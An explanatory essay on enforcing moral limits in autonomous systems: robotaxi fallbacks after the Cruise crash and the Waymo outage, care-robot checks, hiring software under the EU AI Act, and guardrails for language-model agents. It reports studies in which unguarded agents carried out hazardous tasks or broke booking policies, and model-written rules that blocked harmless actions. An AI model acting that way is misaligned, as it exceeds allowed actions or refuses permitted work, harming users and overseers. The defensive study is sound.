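| Rule check before each action | No action that matches the rule goes ahead | The proposed action and the facts in the rule | Permissions, roles and required approvals |
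| Statistical limit on outcomes | The rate of a bad outcome is probably below a ceiling | The outcomes of many past cases | Fairness and other patterns |

### Limits built into the machine

The shuttle's operators may watch the cabin live while a request for help is open, but nobody may record it. The company could enforce the ban by fitting a camera with no storage, so that no software fault in the shuttle could produce a recording. Removing a capability from one device doesn't remove it from others, so the operator's computer could still record the video. Removing the camera altogether would protect privacy better, but then nobody could see a passenger who had pressed the help button.

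Software agents can lose capabilities too. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture in which each language-model agent can access only the data its work requires. The agent can only propose changes to that data, which a separate program commits or refuses.

A council can use geofencing to keep the shuttle off the street outside a women's refuge, where its exterior cameras could record who goes in. At 25 km/h, the shuttle needs about 12 meters to stop with comfortable braking. If its estimated position can be wrong by 3 meters, it has to start braking at least 15 meters before the boundary. The map doesn't record why the boundary is there, so if the refuge moves, the geofence stays at the old address until someone redraws it.

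Flight envelope protection limits a pilot's commands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest extending it to the way other systems interact with people, including systems that have no body. The control barrier function is one modern technique for machines that move. Suppose a care robot must stay at least 1 meter from a resident. At a distance of *d* meters, the remaining margin is *h* = *d* − 1. The controller keeps the speed of approach at or below *kh*, changing a command only as much as this limit requires. With *k* = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 meters per second from 3 meters away, at 0.5 meters per second from 1.5 meters away, and not at all from 1 meter away.

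If the resident walks toward a robot that has its back to a wall, no command can maintain the required distance, so the robot also needs a fallback. The limit restricts only distance, so a robot could follow a resident around all afternoon at 1.1 meters without breaking it.

### Checking each action against a rule

Language-model agents act mostly by calling tools, such as a program that sends money or cancels a booking. Software can check each call before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. In the paper's opening example, a money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the user is asked for confirmation. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan.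 Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

The researchers tested the language in three settings. Without rules, an agent controlling a robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system complied with traffic law in all eight test scenarios. For an agent that writes and runs code, the paper reports that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. In its detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run (79%), or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

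The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results are for known hazards. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of three policies could become rules like these. The policies were for an airline booking agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. A language model wrote most of the third policy for the study. Of 126 relevant requirements, ordinary program code could enforce 93, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it.

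The other requirements mostly concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. A moral ODD would probably contain more conditions like these, so 74% is likely too high for it. The researchers also chose policies that were already fairly precise. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% contained no verifiable requirements.

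They then ran the agents with and without these "symbolic guardrails":

| Agent | Model | Runs with a violation, without guardrails | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline booking | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

There were no violations with guardrails, but this was guaranteed because the study counted as violations exactly what the guardrails block. Task success, a more informative measure here, rose in every row, although only the last two increases were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest it rose because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining what was wrong and can then try something acceptable. In the AgentSpec tests, a rule could end the task instead, which may partly explain why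 the robot's success fell slightly.

### Limiting the rate of bad outcomes

Some moral conditions apply to a pattern of actions rather than to any single one. If the shuttle leaves one wheelchair user at a stop because the ramp is stuck, that may be bad luck, but if it does so every week, the service is unfair. For such cases, the Delft group suggests a probabilistic guarantee. A council could require, for instance, that the shuttle leave at most 5% of wheelchair users' requests unmet.

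The company has to show that the underlying failure rate is below the ceiling, not just the rate observed so far. If 2 of 100 requests failed, it can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate is below about 6.2%, which is above the ceiling. If 4 of 200 failed, the observed rate is the same, but the limit falls to about 4.5%, which meets the ceiling. This calculation assumes that requests are independent and that next year's will resemble this year's, which may not be true if the town moves a stop. Even a valid guarantee doesn't help the people who are left at the stop.

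### Three checks on a care robot

Bensalem and colleagues combine several of these means in a design with three layers. In their care-home example, a caregiver sends the robot to Rooms 12, 15 and 18 with instructions to bring water if needed and not to disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which then passes through three checks:

1. **The plan.** Before the robot observes anything, the first layer confirms that the caregiver may give this order. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours without an override, or goes through a bathroom with the cameras on. It also passes speed limits and forbidden zones to the next layer.
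2. **The current world.** The second layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is inside its five-dimensional operational design domain. A clinical procedure has started in Room 15, so it blocks that visit. It allows the dim corridor to Room 12 at reduced speed.
3. **The movement.** The third layer works continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of the arm as it hands over a glass. In Room 18, rearranged furniture blocks the way, so it reports the obstacle to the layer above, and the robot may need a new plan.

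Each layer relies on the one before. The movement layer, for example, does not check whether the robot is allowed in Room 12, because it relies on the first two layers for that. When layers set different limits, the strictest applies. If the plan's limit is 0.8 meters per second and the limit for the dim corridor is 0.5, the robot drives at 0.5. The paper presents a position and reports no experiments.

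### The chance that all three hold

Suppose the plan check delivers what it promises in 99% of runs. In the runs where it does, the world check does so 98% of the time, and where both do, the movement check does so 99.5% of the time. The chance that all three hold is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

The figures can be multiplied even if the layers do not fail independently, because the second and third figures already take the earlier layers into account. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor, so improving two layers cannot make up for a bad third one. Even at 96.5%, a robot that made 40 rounds a day would break at least one guarantee on about 1.4 of them.

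Testers may instead have measured each layer separately over all runs. The same three figures then leave open whether the failures happen in the same runs. The failure rates are 1%, 2% and 0.5%. If no two failures ever coincide, they affect 3.5% of runs and the robot is safe in 96.5%. If they overlap as much as possible, they affect only 2% and the robot is safe in 98%. Separate figures therefore give only a lower bound:

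*P*(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

Here the bound is almost the same as the product because failures are rare. The difference is larger in the paper's own example, where separate figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 guarantee at least 0.77, while conditional figures of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 give 0.857.

Conditional figures are harder to get because testers have to measure each layer on runs that passed the earlier layers. The usual statistics also assume independent trials, but each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it. If the company replaces the language model, it has to measure everything again.

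### Whether one layer can be enough

Bensalem and colleagues call enforcement within a single layer "categorically insufficient" because what a check can establish depends on when it is made. Checking a robot's plan cannot establish that Room 15 is free, since conditions in the building can differ each time the same plan is carried out. A check at the door cannot establish that the robot will move safely, because it could still bump into someone after it is allowed in.

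This argument is convincing for a care robot, but it shows only that the robot needs checks at three different times. A single program, with no separate components, could check the plan, then the room, then each movement. An appendix acknowledges this and counts such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the claim close to true by definition. The practical case for separate layers is that an auditor can test each one and find out which failed.

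The argument is weaker for agents that only use software, because they have no movement to control. For example, an airline agent must not cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. This condition combines a policy with a current fact, and one check just before the cancellation can establish both. Bensalem and colleagues would still want the agent to check the policy before it observes anything. That order matters when observing is itself harmful. A robot that enters a bathroom with its cameras on to see whether anyone is there has already broken the rule, but looking up a flight date for the passenger who booked it harms nobody.

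They also describe AgentSpec as a tool for the plan layer, although its driving rules cover speed in fog and the distance to the car ahead. A team should therefore work out when each fact in its conditions becomes available, and add a check at each of those times. A single check may be enough for a system with a few tools and one database.

### Outside the model or inside it

The idea of a separate moral check is older than language models. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within its limits. The governor sat between the robot's controller and its weapons. Software turned sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The governor then blocked an attack if any prohibition applied or if no order required it. If the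 attack passed both tests, the governor looked for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. The design assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Other researchers wanted robots that could choose between imperfect options. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) starts from a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcomes of possible actions and picks the most ethical one. The paper took first steps toward separating this engine from the rest of the robot's decision-making, to which an earlier version was closely tied, so that engineers could verify that the robot breaks a rule only for a good ethical reason, such as saving a life. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, also wanted proof that a system chooses correctly,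 but acknowledged that there is no obvious way to implement the human understanding of ethical behavior in a computer. Proving that a robot follows the ethical ranking people gave it does not show that the ranking is right.

With language models, the main alternative is to train the model to behave well. Training can cover conditions that nobody can write as a rule, such as a respectful tone. In the airline tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, without any guardrails. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 both had the full policy in their instructions and still broke rules that a line of code could have enforced. Even a model that failed in 0.1% of cases would make about ten mistakes a day if it handled 10,000 bookings a day.

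An outside rule is also easier to trace, because people can read it and see who is responsible for it. Nobody can point to where a particular condition is in a trained model. It therefore makes sense to put firm limits outside the model and use training for what only judgment can handle. Bensalem and colleagues likewise regard outside rules and training as complementary.

### A wrong condition, perfectly enforced

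Strict enforcement typically fails when the system follows a rule exactly but the rule expresses the wrong condition. Sterling's architecture shows this clearly because its proof covers enforcement of a limit but not whether the limit is right. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is affordable alone, but the two together exceed the budget, so the central program refuses the second. Sterling proves that the program will preserve such a limit whatever the agents propose. If somebody typed $100,000 when the budget was $10,000, the program would enforce the wrong figure just as reliably.

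The rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec failed in several similar ways. One meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove allowed a kettle full of wine. A third limited speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane.

People can also introduce the error when they make a vague rule enforceable. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could enforce this by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They acknowledge that this rule is weaker and involves a trade-off. A customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay" would get nothing, and the log would show no violations.

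The shuttle has a rule of this kind too. It may not leave a stop while a passenger's request for help is open, unless the emergency services ask the operator to move it. Suppose a passenger has a stroke at the last stop before the hospital, which is two minutes away, and the operator cannot reach the emergency services. The shuttle will wait at the stop, as the rule requires, and would pass a test of whether it obeys its rules.

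A rule can wrongly stop a vehicle from driving to a hospital when a human driver would probably ignore the rule and go. To find such errors, reviewers have to compare what happened with the reason written beside the rule. They should check the actions the system blocked as well as those it allowed, since a harmful refusal is easy to miss. The team should also match the strength of the enforcement to its confidence in the condition. Engineers can correct a software rule in an afternoon once they know about the problem, but if they enforced a mistaken condition by leaving out hardware, they may have to rebuild the vehicle.

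## Deciding what happens at the edge

Enforcement can keep the shuttle from leaving a stop or going too fast, but a vehicle on a road is always doing something. When a condition of its domain stops holding, there will be people around it, and its next move affects them. The team has to choose that move in advance for each kind of exit, and it has five options:

| Response | Example | Choose it when |
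|---|---|---|
| Continue with less freedom | The shuttle slows to 10 km/h near a child | A tighter limit still protects what the condition was for |
| Switch to another domain | A taxi leaves the freeway and uses city streets | The other domain's entry conditions already hold |
| Hand over | A driver takes the wheel, or an operator makes a decision | That person has the time, information and authority to act |
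| Stop | The car parks in a bus bay | No permitted way of continuing is left, and stopping there harms people less than moving somewhere else |
| Depart with permission | The car crosses a solid line for an ambulance | Staying inside would do serious harm, and someone entitled to allow the departure has allowed it |

Continuing and switching usually burden people least, so a system should normally try them first, but neither always works. Slowing down helps when the harm depends on speed, but it makes things worse outside a women's refuge, because a shuttle at half speed would film the entrance for twice as long.

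A switch can also move a risk from one group to another. If Waymo's taxis take city streets to avoid freeway roadworks, they meet many more pedestrians.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe default. They call the result a minimal risk condition, although the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, went further by designing its cars to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision.

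On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 2024, the car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. It finally stopped at 8.8 seconds. It might have gone on for up to 100 feet if the trapped woman had not made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement.

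Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software chose between two fallbacks, pulling over or staying put, based on who was involved in a collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software mistook this collision for a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay put in the same situation.

That fixes one mistaken classification. Koopman recommends a more general rule that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under it. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if the car blocks the road. This seems right, because the next misclassified collision may look different.

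The wait would also cause little delay. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose that a car has a collision followed by a pull-over every 100,000 miles, and that waiting 20 seconds for remote staff delays ten other vehicles. The fleet would then cause between 6 and 56 hours of delay, spread over many people, for each collision with a risk of serious injury that the wait made less harmful.

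Koopman can imagine why a company might design the car to move immediately. Robotaxis had already gotten stuck in San Francisco's streets, and the company had faced intense criticism for it.

### A city full of waiting cars

Two years later, the opposite response failed. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

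Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a person a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then told its fleet to pull over and park so it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves.

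Each request was a sensible precaution for one car, but the number of cars caused trouble. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars share a remote staff who can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so the staff get about 13 requests a minute and easily keep up. In a power cut, each car can drive for only 10 minutes before it has to ask again. The staff can release 40 cars a minute, so only 400 can be moving at any time. The other 400 are standing in the road, and each waits about 10 minutes for an answer.

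A fleet of 300 would have hardly any queue for remote help in the same power cut. The number of cars that remote staff can support in a bad hour should therefore be a condition of the domain, just like rain or speed. Even with enough staff, clearing a jam might require freeing particular cars first, because Stanford CIS observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. This is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

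Waymo updated its software so that cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but the Cruise car's pull-over shows that moving promptly can also be the wrong choice. A better remedy is to leave the domain before conditions get bad. When a storm flooded Bay Area streets in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down.

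Public authorities now treat robotaxis stopping in bad places as a safety problem. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on emergencies and major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

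### What a minimal risk condition should minimize

A stop can harm people the usual definition barely covers. If the shuttle stops in its lane on a quiet street at noon, it is a nuisance. If it stops outside a fire station, somebody across town may die waiting for a fire engine. If it stops on an unlit road at midnight, the passenger may be in more danger than before, though the risk of a crash is low.

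Choosing a morally minimal risk condition would require counting harm to everyone the stop affects and comparing the available stopping places. Moving to a better place has its own risks, so the car must first locate the people around it. It should stay still if it cannot detect whether someone is underneath, but a car that has only lost its map data can usually drive slowly to the next bus bay.

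A stop that is harmless for 30 seconds may block an ambulance after 30 minutes, so the car has to keep reassessing its position. The company's fallback design also has to include someone who is responsible for getting the car moving again and people it can send to do so.

No car can guarantee the lowest possible risk, because it can only choose the option with the lowest estimated harm among those it has checked. An honest domain document would state this limit and name the harms included in the estimate.

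### Handing over in time

A handover can involve a decision, control of the vehicle, or both. Rakow and colleagues distinguish delegating a conflict, which makes someone else responsible for resolving it, from transferring it, which is the operational handover of control. When a remote worker confirms that a car may cross a dark intersection, the worker makes the decision, but the car still drives itself.

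One component of their design manages the handover. It estimates the last point at which an answer can still help, explains the conflict to the recipient, and prepares a fallback maneuver in case no answer comes.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, and its domain ends at roadworks 300 meters ahead. If it brakes at a comfortable 2 meters per second squared, it needs 48 meters to stop. It can therefore drive another 252 meters before it has to brake, which takes about 18 seconds. In general, for a distance *d*, a speed *v* and a braking rate *a*, the time available is

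*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

If the driver needs 10 seconds to take over, 8 seconds remain to detect the edge and explain the problem. The car might display this message: "Roadworks end automatic driving in 300 meters. A worker may be in your lane. Take over or the car stops." At four words a second, the driver needs 5 seconds to read it, which leaves the car 3 seconds to recognize the roadworks and compose the message. If the car noticed the roadworks only 100 meters away, it would reach them in less than 4 seconds and should start braking without waiting for the driver to respond.

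The car can gain time by slowing down. If it immediately brakes to 30 km/h, the answer can arrive as late as 33 seconds after detection. That would be enough for a remote operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and would have been 2 seconds too late at the original speed.

Rakow and colleagues want the car to base its explanation on its goals, its beliefs about the situation and its intended action, and to adapt the explanation to what the recipient already knows. A driver who has been watching the road needs less explanation than an operator who is seeing the street for the first time. The explanation should also make clear what the car is unsure of. An operator who reads "possible worker in lane" instead of "worker in lane" may check whether the object is a traffic cone.

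The car must have a fallback ready before it requests help. If it starts searching for a place to stop only when the 18 seconds are up, it has already missed the last feasible point.

### Permission to cross the boundary

Sometimes a boundary is wrong for a particular case. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave it to people to decide when to depart from the boundary. To make this fair to those people, they say a person's ability to control the system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility.

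A driver who gets a warning at the last second is allowed to take over but can't do so in time. In the case of the passenger who had a stroke, the shuttle's operator could have sent the shuttle on but was not allowed to, so it would be unjust to blame the operator for the delay.

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) would leave more to the vehicle, and argue that it should be able to break a traffic rule when this lowers the overall risk of harm. Human drivers already do so, and the law sometimes excuses them. In Britain, for example, someone who drives on a footpath has a defense if they did it to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency.

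A consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales had 178 respondents. In the published responses, most would let an automated car mount the curb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Some opposed any speeding because they thought a tolerance would soon become the real limit. Others would accept speeding for 5 or 10 seconds at most, for instance to finish overtaking.

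Reed and colleagues conclude from such disagreements that more rules will not be enough. They want governments to consult the public and then set an ethical goal function, a formula the car would use to calculate whether keeping or breaking a rule leads to the better result. Passengers would not be able to adjust the formula, since they might put their own safety ahead of pedestrians'. Gros and colleagues later tried to estimate the weights for this kind of formula.

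Both proposals keep people in charge. In the Delft view, people decide on the departure itself, while Reed and colleagues have people decide what counts as a good outcome and let the car decide on the departure. The big advantage of letting the car decide is speed, because a car about to hit a cyclist can't wait 18 seconds for an answer.

But a general formula also permits departures that nobody foresaw when approving it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the car would have to work out whether it is in an emergency, and that nobody can list all the relevant circumstances beforehand. The formula's weights are uncertain too. Other drivers also need to predict what a car will do. Reed and colleagues cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at intersections.

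A standing permission is a reasonable compromise for foreseeable cases. The council could let the shuttle cross a solid line for up to 10 seconds when an ambulance is behind it and the other lane is clear. People would have made the moral decision in advance, and the shuttle would only have to recognize an ambulance and an empty lane. Unusual cases should go to a person when there is enough time.

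That person's powers need limits too. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorize, how the company logs them, and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. The log would show how often the shuttle uses each permission. If the shuttle crosses the same solid line every day, the council should probably move the line or the route.

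### When nobody answers

The person with authority may be out of reach. After the power cut, Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the phone network, and every car might then lose contact with its operator just when it needed one.

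Rakow and colleagues provide for a predefined "best-effort" maneuver if a transfer fails. To choose one, a team can ask which mistake could still be corrected. After a possible collision with a pedestrian, the car should stay still, because it can move later if the wait proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo the injury if it drives off with someone underneath. The shuttle carrying the passenger with a stroke should go on to the hospital, because waiting causes irreversible damage and driving two more minutes along an approved route adds little risk for anyone else.

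The shuttle can do this only if somebody has given it permission in advance. Some emergencies will fit no permission, and a human driver might have saved someone the shuttle leaves without help. This is a drawback of reserving departures for people. A town can reduce it by adding permissions as it learns of new cases, but calling the stop safe would be misleading.

### Problems along the edge

A system near its boundary may keep switching back and forth. Suppose a car is allowed to drive itself only when visibility is at least 100 meters, and patchy fog keeps moving the reading between 95 and 105. The car would prompt the driver to take over, offer to drive again a moment later, and then repeat the cycle. Every handover needs the driver's attention, and the driver may lose track of whether the car is driving itself.

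The usual way to prevent repeated switching at the edge, as in the motorway VODD, is to set stricter conditions for re-entering the domain than for leaving it. The car could hand control to the driver when visibility falls below 100 meters and offer to drive again only after visibility has stayed above 150 meters for 5 minutes.

For a condition that protects someone, the delay should apply only to the return to normal operation. The shuttle should slow down as soon as it detects an unaccompanied child, but it could wait until the child has been clear of the lane for 5 seconds before it speeds up. Driving at 10 km/h instead of 25 km/h for those 5 seconds adds about 3 seconds to the trip. With an average of 4.8 such passes a day, the shuttle would lose about 14 seconds a day.

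Exits can also repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose a taxi service gets 1,000 requests and refuses 40, or 4%. People in the town center make 900 of the requests and have 18 refused, while people in a hillside district with narrow streets make 100 and have 22 refused. At 40 requests a month, a resident of the center can expect fewer than one refusal and a hillside resident about nine. Even if every refusal follows from a defensible rule, the hillside resident cannot rely on the service to get to work.

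A boundary creates burdens besides refusals. If taxis end their trips there, residents of the last permitted street have to live with waiting cars, and passengers have to walk the rest of the way.

Companies can measure this if they record where each exit happens. NHTSA required Cruise to report its vehicles and miles separately for each zip code. A council can use such figures to see that a district gets little service, but not how many requests the company refused there, so it should also ask for the number of refusals and fallback stops. It could cap these in each district and require the company to send a car with a driver when it would otherwise exceed the cap.

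### The shuttle's exit table

The shuttle's team can now write down what happens when each important condition fails. The times are illustrative, like the limits in the shuttle's domain description.

| Event | First response | Who decides next, and by when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccompanied child near the lane | Slow to 10 km/h until the child has been clear for 5 seconds | Nobody needs to | The limit stays |
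| School calendar missing or out of date | Keep to 15 km/h near the gate all day | Head teacher, by the next morning | The limit stays |
| Fog ahead is too thick for the shuttle | Slow down and prepare to stop at the last bus stop before it | Operator, before the last feasible point | Park at that stop and unlock the doors |
| Ambulance behind, solid line to the left | Cross the line if the other lane is clear, under the council's standing permission | Operator, if the ambulance is still stuck after 5 seconds | After 10 seconds, mount the sidewalk at 5 km/h, but only if it is empty |
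| Brake fault at the school gate | Roll clear of the gate at no more than 5 km/h, if nobody is in the way | Operator, immediately | Stop at the first place where the shuttle hides nobody from other drivers |
| Possible contact with a person | Stay still and call emergency services | Operator, after confirming where everyone is | Stay still until responders arrive |
| Passenger's request for help open at a stop | Stay there, with the cabin camera live | Operator, within 60 seconds, even if emergency services cannot be reached | Open the doors for 30 seconds, then drive to the hospital |
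| Connection to the operator lost | Finish the trip and take no new passengers | Duty manager, through a backup phone line | Wait at the final stop with the doors unlocked |

The row for a passenger's request replaces the rule that left the stroke patient waiting. The operator can now send the shuttle on, and the shuttle is permitted to continue on its own if it can't reach the operator. The doors stay open for 30 seconds in case the passenger pressed the button out of fear of another passenger and needs to get out. This delays an ill passenger by the same 30 seconds.

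Events can coincide, so the table also needs an order of priority. Possible contact with a person should come first. If the shuttle may have hit someone and an ambulance then pulls up behind it, the shuttle should not move out of the way, because the ambulance may have come for the person underneath.

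## Applying the method to hiring software and language-model agents

A team building hiring software or a language-model agent can name conditions, record the reasons for them, assign owners, and decide what happens when a condition fails. The content of those conditions will differ from the shuttle's. Nearly every entry in the shuttle's domain concerns a place, a speed or a person nearby. Software that ranks job applicants deals with none of these, and a language-model agent's surroundings are whatever its tools can reach. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues chose hiring as their second case partly because it differs from driving in time pressure, involves no physical machine and affects different people.

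### A scored video interview

In the hypothetical scenario, applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. Software analyzes their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and turns these into scores for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned to do this from interviews with the company's current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who meet it. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation.

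The employer wants to spend less on screening, hopes for a more diverse workforce, and thinks software is less prone to bias than people. Applicants may care more about what the Delft group calls autonomy over self-representation. They can prepare what to say, but they have little control over what software infers from their eyebrow movements. The employer and applicants may also mean different things by "teamwork" or "creativity".

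The Delft paper does not write a boundary for this system. One based on its reasons might contain these conditions:

- The software scores only the words of an answer, not the face or voice.
- It scores a trait only if the employer has published what that trait means for the job.
- Applicants may choose a live interview instead, and those who use the software can see their scores and respond to them.
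- The software may advance an applicant, but only a person may reject one.
- No group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

The first condition excludes much of what the vendor is selling. If the software cannot work without face and voice data, the employer should not use it.

The training data causes another conflict. The software is most reliable for people who resemble current employees, so a purely technical boundary would exclude applicants who do not, though an employer who wants diversity may especially hope to reach them. A person must therefore interview applicants who fall outside the software's domain, and they must never be rejected for falling outside it. If 60 of 500 applicants are outside the domain and each interview takes half an hour, the employer will need 30 hours for interviews that the software was meant to make unnecessary.

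The condition on pass rates needs a different kind of check. Suppose 120 of 400 applicants from one group pass (30%) and 18 of 100 from another (18%). The second rate is 60% of the first. Six more passes in the second group would have met the limit, but the scores don't show which 6 of the 82 rejected people should have passed. The employer can hold all the rejections while people review those 82 applications, which takes about 20 hours at 15 minutes each. The delay can hurt an applicant who has to answer another offer, but a car rarely has such an easy fallback.

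A small employer cannot use this condition reliably. If 12 of 40 applicants from one group pass and 2 of 10 from the other, the rates break the limit, but one more pass in the second group would make them equal. The vendor could pool results from many employers, though pooling might hide discrimination by one of them.

### What European law excludes

The EU's AI Act has a concept similar to the operational design domain, called a system's "intended purpose". This is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". So if a vendor's manual limits a tool to junior jobs but its salespeople offer it for management jobs, the vendor has stated a wider purpose than the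 one in the manual.

Unlike an intended purpose, an ODD has no link to advertising, and it would benefit from one. In the Delft paper's driving scenario, the manufacturer's marketing emphasizes the car's autonomy even though the driver must supervise it constantly. But an intended purpose does not have to include moral reasons, and a provider can accurately describe an objectionable use.

The Act itself sets some moral limits. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Applicants do not work for the employer yet, so whether the ban protects them depends on what "workplace" covers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the word broadly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*,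 the guidelines apply the ban from recruitment to dismissal, and to both employers who use such systems and companies that sell them. The law firm Freshfields also reads the ban as covering candidates during hiring. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

The ban therefore applies to recruitment, but not to every objectionable hiring tool. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which, according to Freshfields, include facial expressions, body movements and typing patterns. The law firm CMS's examples of what the ban does not cover include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and emotions inferred from written text.

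| What a hiring tool does | Does the ban cover it? | Would the boundary above allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infers enthusiasm from the face | Yes | No |
| Infers nervousness from typing rhythm | Yes | No |
| Infers enthusiasm from the wording of a written answer | No | Only if the employer has published enthusiasm as a criterion |
| Detects tiredness from the face | No | No |
| Scores conscientiousness from the face and voice | Unclear | No |

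The Delft system, in the last row, scores conscientiousness, which is a personality trait rather than an emotion, so the ban may not apply. It probably would apply if the software first inferred that an applicant was anxious and then lowered the score. But a model trained to score video directly may have no separate step where an inspector could find such an inference. A moral boundary that excludes all use of faces and voices is easier to check, and it is closer to what an applicant might object to.

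The Act also classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Employers will have to follow the instructions for use, which would make them responsible for staying within the provider's stated conditions. The emotion ban already applies, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

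### Limits for an agent

Suppose the employer also wants a language-model agent to answer applicants' questions, arrange interviews and book travel. Nobody can list all the requests it will receive, but the employer can limit what it may use and whom it may deal with:

| Boundary | A limit the employer can write | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can send messages and book interviews, but has no tool for rejecting anyone | Whether a message discourages someone from continuing |
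| Data | It can read applications and interviewers' calendars | Which details it may repeat, and to whom |
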